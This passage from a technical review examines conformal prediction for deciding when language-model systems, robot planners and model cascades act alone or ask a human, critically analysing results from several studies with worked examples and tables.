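| Economics | 73.9% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Psychology | 54.1% | 94.7% | 83.7% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 95.5% | 82.6% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| GPQA Extended | 35.2% | 91.7% | 75.3% | 87.3% | 61.6% |
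| Health | 34.2% | 93.0% | 84.8% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| LogiQA | 25.7% | 89.2% | 75.6% | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| Law | 6.2% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

In the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, one-option sets reached before the last round were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time. How often the system acted alone varied much more. It reached a one-option set on 98.2% of mathematics questions but only 6.2% of law questions, leaving the other 93.8% of law questions to a person. The 90.0% accuracy for law is based on only about 30 questions, with three errors, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the low seventies to the high nineties.

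Agreement was a poor sign of correctness because the models often persuaded one another of a wrong answer. They disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 MMLU-Pro test questions, and by the last round they all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%). In total, 586 debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer, including those in which the models had agreed from the start.

The final-round prediction sets flagged 480 of those 586 questions, or 81.9%. They also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions the models had unanimously answered correctly. In that round, the conformal step produced only two wrong one-option sets on questions where the models had not all agreed on the wrong answer. But the 81.9% doesn't measure the share of errors the stopping policy would prevent, because the system might have acted on a wrong one-option set in an earlier round.

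### Why refusing raises accuracy

*From Debate to Decision* calls the gain in accuracy "a selection effect, not a reasoning improvement". The conformal step decides which answers the system acts on, but doesn't change any model's answer. Accuracy rises because the system leaves out many questions it would have got wrong.

Of the 4,020 unanimous answers, 586 (14.6%) were wrong. Setting aside every flagged question leaves about 2,445, of which 106 (4.3%) were wrong. This changes none of the answers, but a person now has to deal with the other 1,575 questions, about 1,095 of which the models had already answered correctly.

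Comparing the two stopping rules' accuracy can therefore mislead. In law, the 90.0% accuracy is for a small group of questions on which the models were unusually confident, whereas the 67.9% is for most of the subject. The 22-point gap doesn't mean that a conformal step would help the system answer a typical law question.

The flags helped the reviewer find the models' errors only in some subjects. In physics, 41 of the 89 flagged unanimous answers (46%) were wrong, compared with 9% of all unanimous answers. In law, about 32% of flagged answers were wrong, the same share as among all unanimous answers, because the prediction sets flagged nearly everything.

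On mathematics, the sets failed in the opposite way, letting through 31 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers, because the models gave wrong answers almost as much probability as right ones. The choice of alpha also mattered, because the debate's majority answer was right on about 94% of mathematics questions, so a set with just that answer nearly reached 95% coverage. There was little need to add a second option during calibration, and the remaining errors were within the 5% that the user had accepted.

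The researchers repeated the experiment on five subjects, using five rounds and replacing Qwen-3 32B with Amazon's Nova Pro. The final-round sets flagged 77.4% of 424 unanimous wrong answers and 27.2% of the right ones. One-option sets were right 84.0% to 95.8% of the time, depending on the subject, and law was again the lowest.

Coverage in physics was 90.5% to 92.6% in this second experiment, against a target of 95%. In the first experiment, the researchers repeated the random split 20 times, and coverage varied with a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points. A shortfall of up to 4.5 points is larger than random splitting would usually produce. It also weakens the limit on errors, which depends on coverage. If the sets miss the right answer 9.5% of the time instead of 5%, the error rate among one-option sets can be almost twice as high as the user expects.

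### Medical questions with missing facts

All these exam questions included the correct answer among the options and gave the facts needed to find it. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a medical question lacks a fact it needs. They used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, and from AMBOSS, a private collection. GPT-4.1-mini removed a key detail from each question, the kind a patient might fail to mention. The researchers tested the original and shortened questions, each with and without an added option to abstain.

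The researchers computed prediction sets at an alpha of 10%, using 30% of the questions for calibration. As in the earlier studies, models were generally less accurate where their average sets were larger. But in some tests with GPT-4.1, accuracy and average set size both rose when the researchers added the option to abstain. These are averages for whole tests, so they don't show how often a one-option set was right.

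Removing a key detail enlarged the sets less than adding an option to abstain did. This is a concern for a system that acts on one-option sets, because a doctor would want a missing fact to have a large effect. If a model still gives one diagnosis most of the probability when the fact is missing, the set may have one option even though the question can't be answered safely.

People also judged a sample of the shortened questions and considered abstention appropriate in 77.55% of cases. They agreed with 71.43% of the model's abstentions, but the model abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where they thought it should. These figures measure whether the model picked the "abstain" option, not how many options its prediction set contained.

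Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains without good reason, but their figures give little support for this. A model that abstained on randomly chosen questions would have been right to abstain about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the model they tested. The sample also seems to have been small. The percentages are consistent with 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, and a model that abstained on seven and was right to do so on five.

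### Guarantees for the cases acted on

Some conformal methods promise coverage among selected cases instead of all cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the promise as

P(right option is in the set | the case is selected) ≥ 1 − alpha

If the selected cases are those with one-option sets, this would limit the error rate of unaided actions to alpha.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a general way to obtain such a guarantee. The developer applies the same selection rule to the calibration cases and computes tau only from those it selects. The rule must treat calibration and new cases alike, so that the selected cases remain exchangeable.

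Calibrating on selected cases is simple when selection depends only on the input. Suppose a developer selects cases where the model's highest probability is at least 0.80, and 400 of 1,000 calibration cases qualify. For an alpha of 5%, the developer sorts the scores of those 400 cases and uses the score at rank 381 to set tau. In each selected case, the second most likely option has a probability of at most 0.20. If tau is above 0.20, no set has more than one option, and on average at least 95% of the selected cases have a set containing the right option.

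If tau is 0.20 or lower, some sets may again have two options. Acting only on the one-option sets would then be a second selection, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also leaves the developer with less calibration data, since 600 of the 1,000 labelled cases no longer help to set tau.

Selecting by set size is harder, because the size depends on tau and tau depends on which cases the rule selects. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, solve this for a batch of new cases by repeatedly tightening the error level. Suppose a batch has 1,000 instructions and alpha is 10%:

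1. At a level of 10%, 600 instructions have one-option sets. This is 60% of the batch, so the new level is 60% of 10%, or 6%.
2. At 6%, the sets are larger and 500 of these instructions still have one option. The new level is 5%.
3. At 5%, 480 are left, and the new level is 4.8%.
4. At 4.8%, all 480 still have one option, so the procedure stops.

The procedure works because it chooses a level low enough to make the limit from the start of this section equal to alpha. For example, sets at a level of 4.8% should miss the right option in no more than about 48 of 1,000 cases. Even if all 48 misses fall among the 480 selected instructions, the error rate there is 10%. The formal proof is harder because the same data determine both the level and the selection.

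In this example, the robot acts alone on 480 instructions instead of 600, so it asks for help 120 more times. When one-option sets are rare, the procedure may select nothing. In the law questions, 1.5% of sets had one option at an alpha of 5%, so the next alpha would be 0.075%. Setting a threshold for that alpha requires more than 1,300 calibration questions. The researchers had 550, so every set would contain all ten options.

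The guarantee from Gazin and colleagues also depends on having a batch of cases. It limits the false coverage rate, the expected share of misses among selected cases, and counts a batch with no selected cases as having no errors. If a robot receives one instruction at a time, each batch has one case, so the guarantee means only that the probability of a case being both selected and wrong is at most alpha. Ordinary conformal prediction already ensures this.

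The second method, InfoSCOP, first uses part of the calibration set to discard cases that are unlikely to produce short sets. It then calibrates on similar cases from the other part. Because more of the remaining cases qualify, the error level needs less tightening, and in some tasks the final sets are even smaller than uncorrected ones. The drawback is that each step has fewer calibration cases. When the goal was only to exclude at least one option, the first step did not clearly help and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

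*From Debate to Decision* suggests conformal risk control as a future remedy. This method lets the user limit the average of a chosen loss instead of the miss rate, provided the loss never increases when a set grows. In its standard form, the average is still over all cases. Even if wrong one-option sets were limited to 5% of all cases, the error rate among one-option sets would still depend on how common those sets are.

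A developer can also measure the error rate by fixing tau and then checking one-option sets from new cases. Five errors in 311 sets, as in physics, would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3.4%, whereas coverage alone gives a limit of 10.5%. The result applies only to cases from the same source, and the developer can't use those labels to adjust tau afterwards. Collecting enough sets is slow where the system seldom acts alone. At the rate seen in law, finding 311 would require running the models on about 21,000 questions.

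## Is set size better than a plain confidence cut-off?

Developers can measure how often a system is right when it acts alone, whichever rule they use to decide when it acts. The simplest rule, which needs no prediction set, is to act if the most probable option's probability reaches a cut-off, say 0.95, and otherwise ask a human. Prediction sets take more work to compute and explain, so they are worth using only if they have an advantage over this cut-off.

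### How the two rules relate

Call the highest probability p1 and the second highest p2. A set has exactly one option when

p1 ≥ tau and p2 < tau

If tau is above 0.5, the second condition follows from the first, and the rule is identical to a cut-off on p1. This happened with the mathematics questions in *From Debate to Decision*, the study of three debating models. At an alpha of 10%, tau was 0.874 after the last round, so the system acted when the top answer had a probability of at least 0.874 and otherwise produced an empty set. A threshold this high can arise only if the model's best guess is right at least as often as the user's coverage target requires.

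If tau is low, the most probable option almost always reaches it, so the decision depends on the second most probable option. On the physics questions, at an alpha of 5%, tau was 0.027 after the last round. With ten options, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 0.10, so the system acted whenever the second had less than 0.027. The table applies three of the study's thresholds to invented probabilities.

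| Threshold | Probabilities | Options in the set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.874 (mathematics, alpha 10%) | 0.90, 0.10 | 1 | Act |
| 0.874 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.26 (mathematics, alpha 5%) | 0.70, 0.30 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.26 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | Act |
| 0.027 (physics, alpha 5%) | 0.90, 0.08, eight others sharing 0.02 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.027 | 0.80, nine others at about 0.022 each | 1 | Act |

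At a threshold of 0.26, the system acts on an answer with a probability of 0.50 but asks about one with a probability of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.027, it acts on an answer at 0.80 but asks about one at 0.90. A cut-off on the top probability would never act on the less probable answer while asking about the more probable one. If the probabilities were accurate, the system would be acting on the riskier answer in both pairs, because the chance that the top answer is wrong is 1 minus its probability, however the remaining probability is divided among the other answers.

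Chow's rule, which rejects the cases with the lowest top probability, is the best rule when the probabilities are accurate. Set size can do better only if the probabilities are wrong and the runner-up's probability gives some indication of the error. It could, because a single strong runner-up may reflect a real ambiguity, as with the two bowls, while small probabilities spread over nine options may mean very little.

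The set-size rule and a plain confidence cut-off can disagree only when the top probability falls within a certain range. With ten options and a tau of 0.027, the system always acts alone under the set-size rule if the top probability is above 0.973 and never does if it is below about 0.757. In law, where tau was 0.003, the range is only about 0.973 to 0.997, so the set-size rule is close to a very strict confidence cut-off.

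With two options, the two rules always agree, because the runner-up's probability is 1 − p1. Ties aside, the system acts when the top probability is above 0.70, whether tau is 0.30 or 0.70. Otherwise it asks a person, because the set has two options at a tau of 0.30 and none at 0.70. More generally, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that two target error levels can produce the same number of one-option sets but different error rates. A user who wants the system to ask for help in 20% of cases may therefore find two settings that do this. A cut-off on the top probability is easier to adjust, because raising it never reduces the number of requests for help.

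### A comparison on the same questions

*From Debate to Decision* compares the sets with three simpler rules, all using the same pooled probabilities:

- The fixed cut-off lets the system act if the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95.
- The tuned cut-off works the same way, but the researchers chose its value separately for each subject and round.
- The entropy rule lets the system act if the probabilities are concentrated enough. Entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out.

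Entropy and set size can rank the same cases in opposite orders. In the two physics examples in the table, the entropy is about 0.42 for the answer at 0.90 and 0.94 for the answer at 0.80. A model using entropy would therefore ask about the answer at 0.80 first, while a model using set size would act on that answer and ask about the one at 0.90.

The researchers tuned the confidence cut-off and the entropy rule on the calibration half of the questions. For each rule, they tried every value that occurred there and chose the one that let the system act most often while keeping at least 95% of the answers it acted on right. The prediction sets had a different target, 95% coverage.

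The comparison covers the models' 4,020 unanimous final answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. Of these answers, 586 were wrong. The counts in brackets and the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set, alpha 5% | 81.9% (480) | 31.9% (1,095) | 30% |
| Fixed cut-off, 0.95 | 79.4% (465) | 26.8% (920) | 34% |
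| Tuned cut-off | 79.7% (467) | 33.5% (1,150) | 29% |
| Entropy rule | 80.0% (469) | 35.1% (1,205) | 28% |

The sets did slightly better than the two tuned rules in both respects. Compared with the fixed cut-off, they caught 15 more wrong answers but flagged about 175 more right ones, or about 12 needless requests for each extra error caught. The fixed cut-off is not necessarily the better filter, because raising it above 0.95 would also catch more errors, with more and more needless requests for each one. The two rules could be equally good, with the sets set more strictly. The paper concludes only that the simple rules catch a comparable share of errors.

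Results differ widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. Each cell below gives the share of wrong answers flagged, then the share of right answers flagged.

| Subject | Prediction set | Fixed cut-off | Tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% / 0.6% | 60.0% / 6.3% | 20.0% / 0.3% |
| Physics | 70.7% / 8.4% | 69.0% / 10.0% | 41.4% / 3.5% |
| Economics | 62.0% / 26.5% | 52.0% / 25.7% | 66.0% / 37.6% |
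| Chemistry | 82.5% / 18.8% | 77.8% / 10.5% | 66.7% / 5.9% |
| Health | 88.1% / 69.3% | 82.1% / 53.4% | 95.5% / 86.6% |

In mathematics, the fixed cut-off caught 21 of the 35 wrong answers and the sets caught only four, because the sets flagged a wrong answer only when another answer reached the 0.26 threshold, whereas the cut-off flagged any answer below 0.95. Catching the extra 17 errors required about 36 more needless requests, which many users would accept. The sets did best against the fixed cut-off in economics, where they caught five more errors with about three more needless requests, though a difference of five could easily be chance.

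In chemistry, the tuned cut-off did what the researchers had tuned it to do. It accepted about 465 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 95.7% of the answers it accepted were right. *From Debate to Decision* calls this a poor trade because the cut-off missed a third of the wrong answers. The sets caught ten more errors but made about 64 more needless requests for human help. Whether that is worth it depends on how serious an error is.

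Ren and colleagues' robot trials don't show whether set size is better than a confidence cut-off for deciding when to ask. KnowNo, which uses set size, asked less often than Simple Set, which acts alone only above a cut-off. That seems to favour sets, but the two methods also gave people different shortlists, and a plan fails if the shortlist lacks the right option.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

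*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses set size to choose between two models instead of between a model and a person. A cascade sends each question to a small model first and to a larger one only if necessary. Many cascades use a confidence cut-off to decide when the larger model is needed, so the paper directly tests whether set size can replace one.

The small model answers each question 16 times, and the system uses the share of replies that choose an option as that option's probability. If exactly one option reaches tau, the system returns it. Otherwise the larger model also answers 16 times, with its own threshold. There is no person to ask, so if the larger model's set doesn't have exactly one option either, the system returns that model's most frequent answer.

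Dou and colleagues tested pairs of models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral and Phi) on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, for a total of 72 comparisons. The rival rules passed a question on if too few of the 16 replies agreed, if the replies' entropy was too high, or at random. Set size gave higher accuracy than the best rival in 49 comparisons, tied in 6 and lost in 17. It was ahead by at least one percentage point in 24 comparisons and behind by at least that much in only three. The largest gains were 4.6 points for Ministral on MathQA and 4.3 points for Phi on GPQA-Diamond, although the Phi gain amounts to only six of 139 questions.

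The design makes these wins hard to interpret. For each comparison, the researchers tried 15 settings of their method and 12 of the rival rules, then reported the best-scoring setting of each on the test questions. A real user has to choose a setting before seeing the answers. Picking the best result afterwards inflates both scores and slightly favours the researchers' method, which had more settings. Ten of its 15 settings also accepted sets with two or even three options and returned the most frequent option, so some of the wins may not come from the one-option rule.

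The comparison also leaves out cost. Sending more questions to the larger model usually raises accuracy, and the set rule could send every question to it. But the strictest agreement cut-off, 0.9, still accepted the small model's answer whenever at least 15 of the 16 replies agreed. None of the 12 rival settings always used the larger model.

At an alpha of 10%, the set rule sent every question to the larger model in 33 of the 72 comparisons. In those cases the system ran both models on every question, at a cost of 3.7 units per question instead of 2.7 for the larger model alone. On MMLU with the Llama models, the system using the set rule answered 75.1% of questions correctly at an average cost of 2.86 units, while the larger model alone answered 74.8% correctly at a cost of 2.70.

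The Ministral models' results on MMLU allow a fairer comparison because two settings had nearly the same average cost. The set rule was right on 83.7% of questions at an average cost of 2.01, and an agreement cut-off of 0.8 was right on 82.5% at 1.97. This is some evidence for set size, but it comes from one pair of settings on one benchmark.

### When every set keeps every option

The method did worst with the Phi models on AGI-Eval, a collection of questions from standardized exams. The small model produced no one-option sets at any alpha the researchers tried, so every question went to the larger model. The system answered 45.7% correctly, compared with 51.0% for the larger model alone.

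Dou and colleagues explain that the small Phi model spread its replies so widely that each set kept all or nearly all the options. This spread makes one-option sets rare, but the threshold, tau, can make them impossible. If alpha is 10% and, in 12% of the calibration questions, none of the 16 replies chose the right option, tau falls to zero and every option enters every set. The model could then give the same answer to a new question all 16 times, and the system would still pass the question to a human, whereas an agreement cut-off would accept the answer.

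Full sets also make the coverage results look better than they are, because a set that contains every possible answer can't miss the right one. At an alpha of 10%, the sets never missed the right answer in 22 of the 72 comparisons.

The low accuracy on AGI-Eval needs a separate explanation. Dou and colleagues attribute it to the last step, in which the system returns the most frequent answer within the larger model's set instead of the most frequent answer overall. But any set that isn't empty contains the most frequent answer, so the two should be the same except when answers tie. Their explanation for one of the method's wins has the same problem. With the Llama models on MMLU-Pro, at an alpha of 10%, the system was right on 56.4% of questions, compared with about 55.2% for the larger model alone using the same replies. They say the set removes rare answers before the vote, but that cannot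 change which answer is most frequent. The gain also cannot have come from a better choice of which questions to pass on, because every question went to the larger model.

Dou and colleagues suggest using the larger model alone if the small model accepts too few calibration questions. At their prices, the cascade saves money only if the small model accepts more than 1/2.7, or about 37%, of questions. At an alpha of 10%, the small model exceeded that share in 31 of the 72 comparisons.

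### What the set adds

*From Debate to Decision* points out that its simple rules come with no guarantee. A cut-off tuned on past cases can miss its accuracy target. In law, the researchers aimed for 95% accuracy, but the tuned cut-off accepted only about 11 of the models' unanimous answers, and two of those were wrong.

A developer can also give a confidence cut-off a guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) argues that acting on one-option sets to raise accuracy is an incorrect use of conformal prediction. It instead recommends selective classification, which can guarantee the accuracy of accepted answers with high probability.

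To do this, the developer can start with a strict cut-off and lower it step by step. At each step, the developer counts how many calibration cases the system would act on and how many of those it gets wrong, and stops before the plausible error rate exceeds the target. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of actions are wrong, the first step needs at least 59 accepted cases with no errors. If a lower cut-off accepts 400 cases, no more than 12 may be wrong. In a subject like law, the developer might never find 59 such cases, and the system would then always ask a human.

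This guarantee concerns the actions themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has the same aim for a language model that either gives one answer or abstains. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for limiting only the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. The paper argues that users can already see whether the model has answered, so they would rather know how likely the answer is to be right when it does.

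Coverage, by contrast, depends on what happens to the larger sets. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) observes that emptying every set that doesn't have exactly one member turns any conformal method into a classifier that can abstain, but every abstention then counts as a miss. The invented robot was right on 50 of its 60 unaided instructions, and its 40 larger sets all contained the right option. If it discarded those 40 shortlists and reported only that it was unsure, its coverage would drop from 90% to 50%. The guarantee is therefore useful only if someone uses the shortlists. In *Conformal Cascade*, the larger model ignores them and starts again with the full list of options.

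The shortlist can save a human reviewer work. After the last round of debate, at an alpha of 5%, the average set in physics held only 1.27 of the ten options, but the sets in law were much larger and saved the reviewer little reading. A system with a plain cut-off could also show its two or three most probable options, but the user would not know how often such a list contains the right one.

A developer can use both rules. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses two thresholds, one to decide which cases the system accepts and another to decide how many options it returns for each accepted case. A robot could similarly use a confidence cut-off to decide whether to act and a prediction set to decide what to ask. The developer would compute tau only from separate calibration cases that fell below the cut-off, so that the coverage guarantee applied to the shortlists people see. In the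 example with the two bowls, the top probability of 0.48 would be too low for the robot to act, so it would use the set to ask whether the person meant the plastic bowl or the metal one.

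## How should the error level be chosen, and can requests be reduced?

A lower target error level, alpha, usually means fewer wrong actions and more requests for help. The right level depends on how bad an error is compared with the burden of a request, so two people using the same system may need different settings. A developer can try to improve the model or its scores so the system requests help less often at the same alpha.

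### What a looser setting costs

The physics results in *From Debate to Decision*, from before the three models debated, show what a user gains and loses by changing alpha. The table scales these results to 1,000 questions and adds two extremes, always asking and never asking. It assumes the person always answers correctly.

| Setting | Decided alone | Wrong | Requests | Requests saved per extra error, compared with the row above |
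|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | – |
| Alpha 1% | 40 | 0 | 960 | No errors seen |
| Alpha 5% | 478 | 8 | 522 | 55 |
| Alpha 10% | 692 | 54 | 308 | 4.6 |
| Never ask | 1,000 | 165 | 0 | 2.8 |

Raising the error level from 5% to 10% reduces requests by 214 but adds about 46 errors, so it is better only if an error is less than about 4.6 times as bad as a request. If an error is as bad as ten requests, the 5% level is equivalent to 522 + 8 × 10 = 602 requests, compared with 848 at 10%. If an error is only as bad as four requests, the totals are 554 and 524, so the 10% level is slightly better.

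Among these five settings, 5% is the best choice if one error is as bad as about 5 to 55 requests. For the robot with the two bowls, where a mistake could start a fire, an error is far worse than 55 requests, so its owner should choose 1% or have the robot ask every time. Even 1% might not be safe enough, because only about 26 of the 650 test questions had a one-option set at that level. All 26 answers were right, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%.

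In general, if an error costs E and a request costs R, the expected cost per case is

cost = E × P(one option, wrong) + R × P(no option or several)

A looser setting lowers this cost if E/R is smaller than the number of requests it avoids per extra error. The physics figure of 4.6 is based on only about 30 extra errors in the test data, so the true value could plausibly be between 3.5 and 7.

The formula leaves out failures in which a request comes with a shortlist that lacks the right answer. This happened in about 41 of the 522 requests at an alpha of 5%, and in about 52 of the 308 at 10%. If the person can only choose from the shortlist or stop the system, as in KnowNo, these cases end without a result. A user who minds that would need to add a third term to penalize it.

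### Why alpha does not express these costs

Alpha limits how often the set lacks the right option. Wrong actions and faulty shortlists count equally toward this limit, even though a person could still correct a shortlist, and requests do not count. The same alpha can therefore lead to very different numbers of wrong actions, faulty shortlists and requests, as the other results in *From Debate to Decision* show. The figures are again per 1,000 questions before any debate.

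| Questions | Requests at 5% | Wrong at 5% | Requests at 10% | Wrong at 10% | Requests saved per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 251 | 27 | 80 | 36 | 19 |
| Health | 797 | 17 | 496 | 37 | 15 |
| Chemistry | 567 | 11 | 343 | 41 | 7.5 |
| LogiQA | 854 | 13 | 612 | 48 | 6.9 |
| Physics | 522 | 8 | 308 | 54 | 4.6 |

A user who considers one error as bad as ten requests should choose an error level of 10% for mathematics and health, but 5% for the other three. They could not work this out from the definition of alpha. The figures for mathematics and health are rough, because each depends on fewer than ten extra errors in the test data.

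A plain confidence cut-off is easier to derive from costs. If the model's probabilities are accurate, acting on an answer with probability p1 has an expected cost of (1 − p1) × E, and asking costs R. The system should act when p1 is above 1 − R/E, which is 0.90 if an error costs ten times as much as a request. Models' probabilities are seldom accurate enough for this, so the developer would still need to check the cut-off on labelled cases.

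To choose alpha, a developer can run the system on labelled cases at several levels, count the wrong actions and requests at each, weight them by how undesirable they are, and pick the level with the lowest total. The developer should then compute the threshold tau from different cases, because the coverage guarantee assumes that alpha was fixed without using the data that sets tau.

### When a looser setting adds requests

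The system asks a person in two situations, which respond to the threshold in opposite ways:

P(ask) = P(runner-up ≥ tau) + P(top option < tau)

Raising alpha raises tau, which lowers the first term but raises the second. Once few runners-up are left to remove, raising alpha further mostly adds requests.

The mathematics questions had reached this point at an alpha of 10%. Before any debate, tau was 0.395, 92.0% of the sets had exactly one option, and the average set size was 0.92. The one-option sets account for that whole average, so nearly all the remaining 8% must have been empty. With almost no runners-up left to remove, a higher alpha could only have increased the number of requests.

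These empty sets arose because the models were more accurate than the user required. Their top answer was right on 91.7% of questions, so sets containing only that answer would have exceeded the 90% coverage target. Conformal calibration is designed to keep coverage close to the target, which here was possible only by rejecting some top answers. In about 33 of the 80 requests per 1,000 questions, the models' top answer was right.

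*From Debate to Decision* treats an empty set as an anomaly that calls for a full manual review. That makes sense if the models have spread their probability over many options. But in mathematics, many sets were empty only because alpha was set high, and a full review takes the most human effort of any request.

A developer can avoid empty sets by always keeping the top option. This preserves the guarantee, because adding an option cannot remove the right answer from a set. But the system would then act on almost every mathematics question. This would avoid the 80 requests but add about 47 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error is less than 1.7 times as bad as a request.

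The same effect appeared when the system stopped at the first one-option set. After four rounds, 98.2% of mathematics questions had reached a one-option set at an alpha of 5%, compared with 97.8% at 10%. The difference is only about three of the 676 test questions, but it shows that a user who accepts more errors can also get slightly more requests.

### Smaller sets or more one-option sets?

Much of the theory of conformal prediction concerns average set size, but the number of requests depends on how many sets have exactly one option.

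Suppose one method gives two options for each of ten instructions. The average size is 2, and the robot asks ten times. Another method gives one option for each of eight instructions and seven for each of the other two, so the average size is 2.2, but the robot asks only twice. Most users would probably prefer the second method, even though its shortlists are longer on average.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* proposes a score, called SOCOP, that takes this into account. For each input, it considers sets made up of the most probable options and gives each set a cost:

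cost of a set = (1 if it has more than one option) + λ × number of options − η × total probability of its options

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for including each option, while η sets the reward for the probability that the included options carry. The best set is the one with the lowest total penalty after subtracting the reward. It is empty when η is zero and grows as η rises. An option's nonconformity score is the value of η at which the option first enters the best set. The developer then calibrates a cut-off for these scores in the usual way, so the coverage guarantee holds.

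Suppose one instruction has options with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. With λ at 0.2, adding the second option to the first raises the penalty by 1.2, because the set now has more than one option, and raises the total probability by 0.20, a ratio of 6. Adding the second and third options together raises the penalty by 1.4 and the probability by 0.28, a ratio of 5. Both options therefore enter the set when η reaches 5. If another instruction's options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.41, 0.03 and 0.01, the second option enters when η reaches 1.2/0.41, or about 2.9. With a cut-off of 4, the robot would act on the first instruction and ask about two options for the second.

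SOCOP adds options more readily to a set that will go to a person anyway, because making that set larger does little further harm. This raises coverage on those cases, so more of the other sets can have a single option while overall coverage stays at the target.

λ determines how strong this effect is. If λ is very large, the fixed penalty of 1 hardly matters, and options enter in order of probability, as they do with the plain score. If λ is zero, all the remaining options enter together when η reaches 1/(1 − p1), so each set contains either the top option alone or the whole list, depending only on the top probability. This is a plain confidence cut-off, and the shortlist is useless because it includes every option. SOCOP can therefore be seen as a compromise between the plain score and a confidence cut-off.

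In tests on image classification and multiple-choice questions for language models, SOCOP raised the frequency of one-option sets, sometimes by over 20%, with little effect on average set size. SOCOP's formula does not penalize empty sets, although they also lead to requests. The paper reports that empty sets were extremely rare in its experiments, but the mathematics results above show that this depends on the model and alpha. SOCOP requires no further training of the model. It needs only the model's probabilities and a calibration set, plus some separate data if the developer wants to tune λ.

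### Learning a better score

Another way to reduce requests is to replace the letter probabilities, which may be overconfident or favour certain letters. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) describes CP-OPT, a method that learns a new score for each option from questions with known answers, aiming for the smallest average set that still contains the right option at the target rate. It works with any pre-trained language model.

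CP-OPT keeps the coverage guarantee as long as the calibration questions are separate from the training questions. The developer therefore needs two labelled collections instead of the one needed for the plain score.

Average set size is a poor guide to workload. At a target of 95% coverage, with the Llama-3 model and MMLU questions extended to 15 options, CP-OPT reduced the average set from 7.69 options to 7.18, but the share of one-option sets also fell, from 8.81% to 6.69%. A system that acts only on one-option sets would therefore have made about 21 more requests per 1,000 questions, though with slightly shorter lists.

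With Gemma-2 and the usual four options, the share of one-option sets rose from 17.71% to 37.62%, which would save about 199 requests per 1,000 questions. The increase would also lower the upper limit on the error rate among one-option sets from 28% to 13%, but the error rate itself might not fall.

### Training the planner for smaller sets

*CoFineLLM* changes the language model itself. A model normally learns to give the right answer a high probability, without regard to the threshold that will later decide whether the robot acts. CoFineLLM includes that threshold in the training. For each training example, it minimizes

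loss = −log p(right action) + λ × [right action is in the set] × max(0, p(strongest rival) − tau)

The first term is the usual one and rewards probability on the right action. The second penalizes the most probable wrong action if its probability is above tau, but only when the right action is also in the set. Suppose tau is 0.30. If the right action has a probability of 0.55 and the most probable wrong action has 0.40, the second term is λ × 0.10, and training pushes the wrong action's probability down towards tau. If the right action has 0.20 and the wrong one has 0.60, the second term is zero because the right action is not in the set, so the model first has to learn which action is right.

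In practice, the program replaces the yes-or-no condition with a smooth curve because training requires a loss that changes gradually. It also recomputes tau from a calibration set at regular intervals, since the model's probabilities change during training.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma3-1B, a small model that controlled a simulated robot on a grid. The robot had six possible actions, such as turning left or picking something up, and received missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The researchers used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing. Before training, the model was so often confidently wrong that every prediction set contained all six actions and the robot asked for help at every step.

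The table compares CoFineLLM with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the first term of the loss. The researchers trained CoFineLLM for 95% coverage and tested it at that level and others. The results are averages over three runs.

| Target coverage | Steps with a request: ordinary | Steps with a request: CoFineLLM | Missions without a request: ordinary | Missions without a request: CoFineLLM |
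|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate at 95% coverage from 100% to 12.7%, and adding the conformal term reduced it by another three percentage points. The term's benefit was larger at lower coverage levels and almost disappeared at 96%, only one point above the level used in training. At 95%, the robot still needed help at least once in about half of its missions.

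The researchers also tried an earlier conformal loss, which has no separate term for the right answer's probability. When the model was confidently wrong, small changes in the model hardly affected this loss, so training made no progress and the robot kept asking for help at every step.

Measured coverage was well above the target. At a target of 85%, for example, both fine-tuned models completed 96% to 97% of missions correctly, possibly because several routes can complete the same mission while calibration uses only one of them. The sets were larger than the target required, so a better calibration procedure might reduce requests further without new training.

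The guarantee still holds after fine-tuning if the developer computes a new tau for the finished model. The developer should use new calibration missions for this, because training has already used the earlier ones to update the threshold. CoFineLLM therefore needs the most data of these methods. It also needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most closed models.

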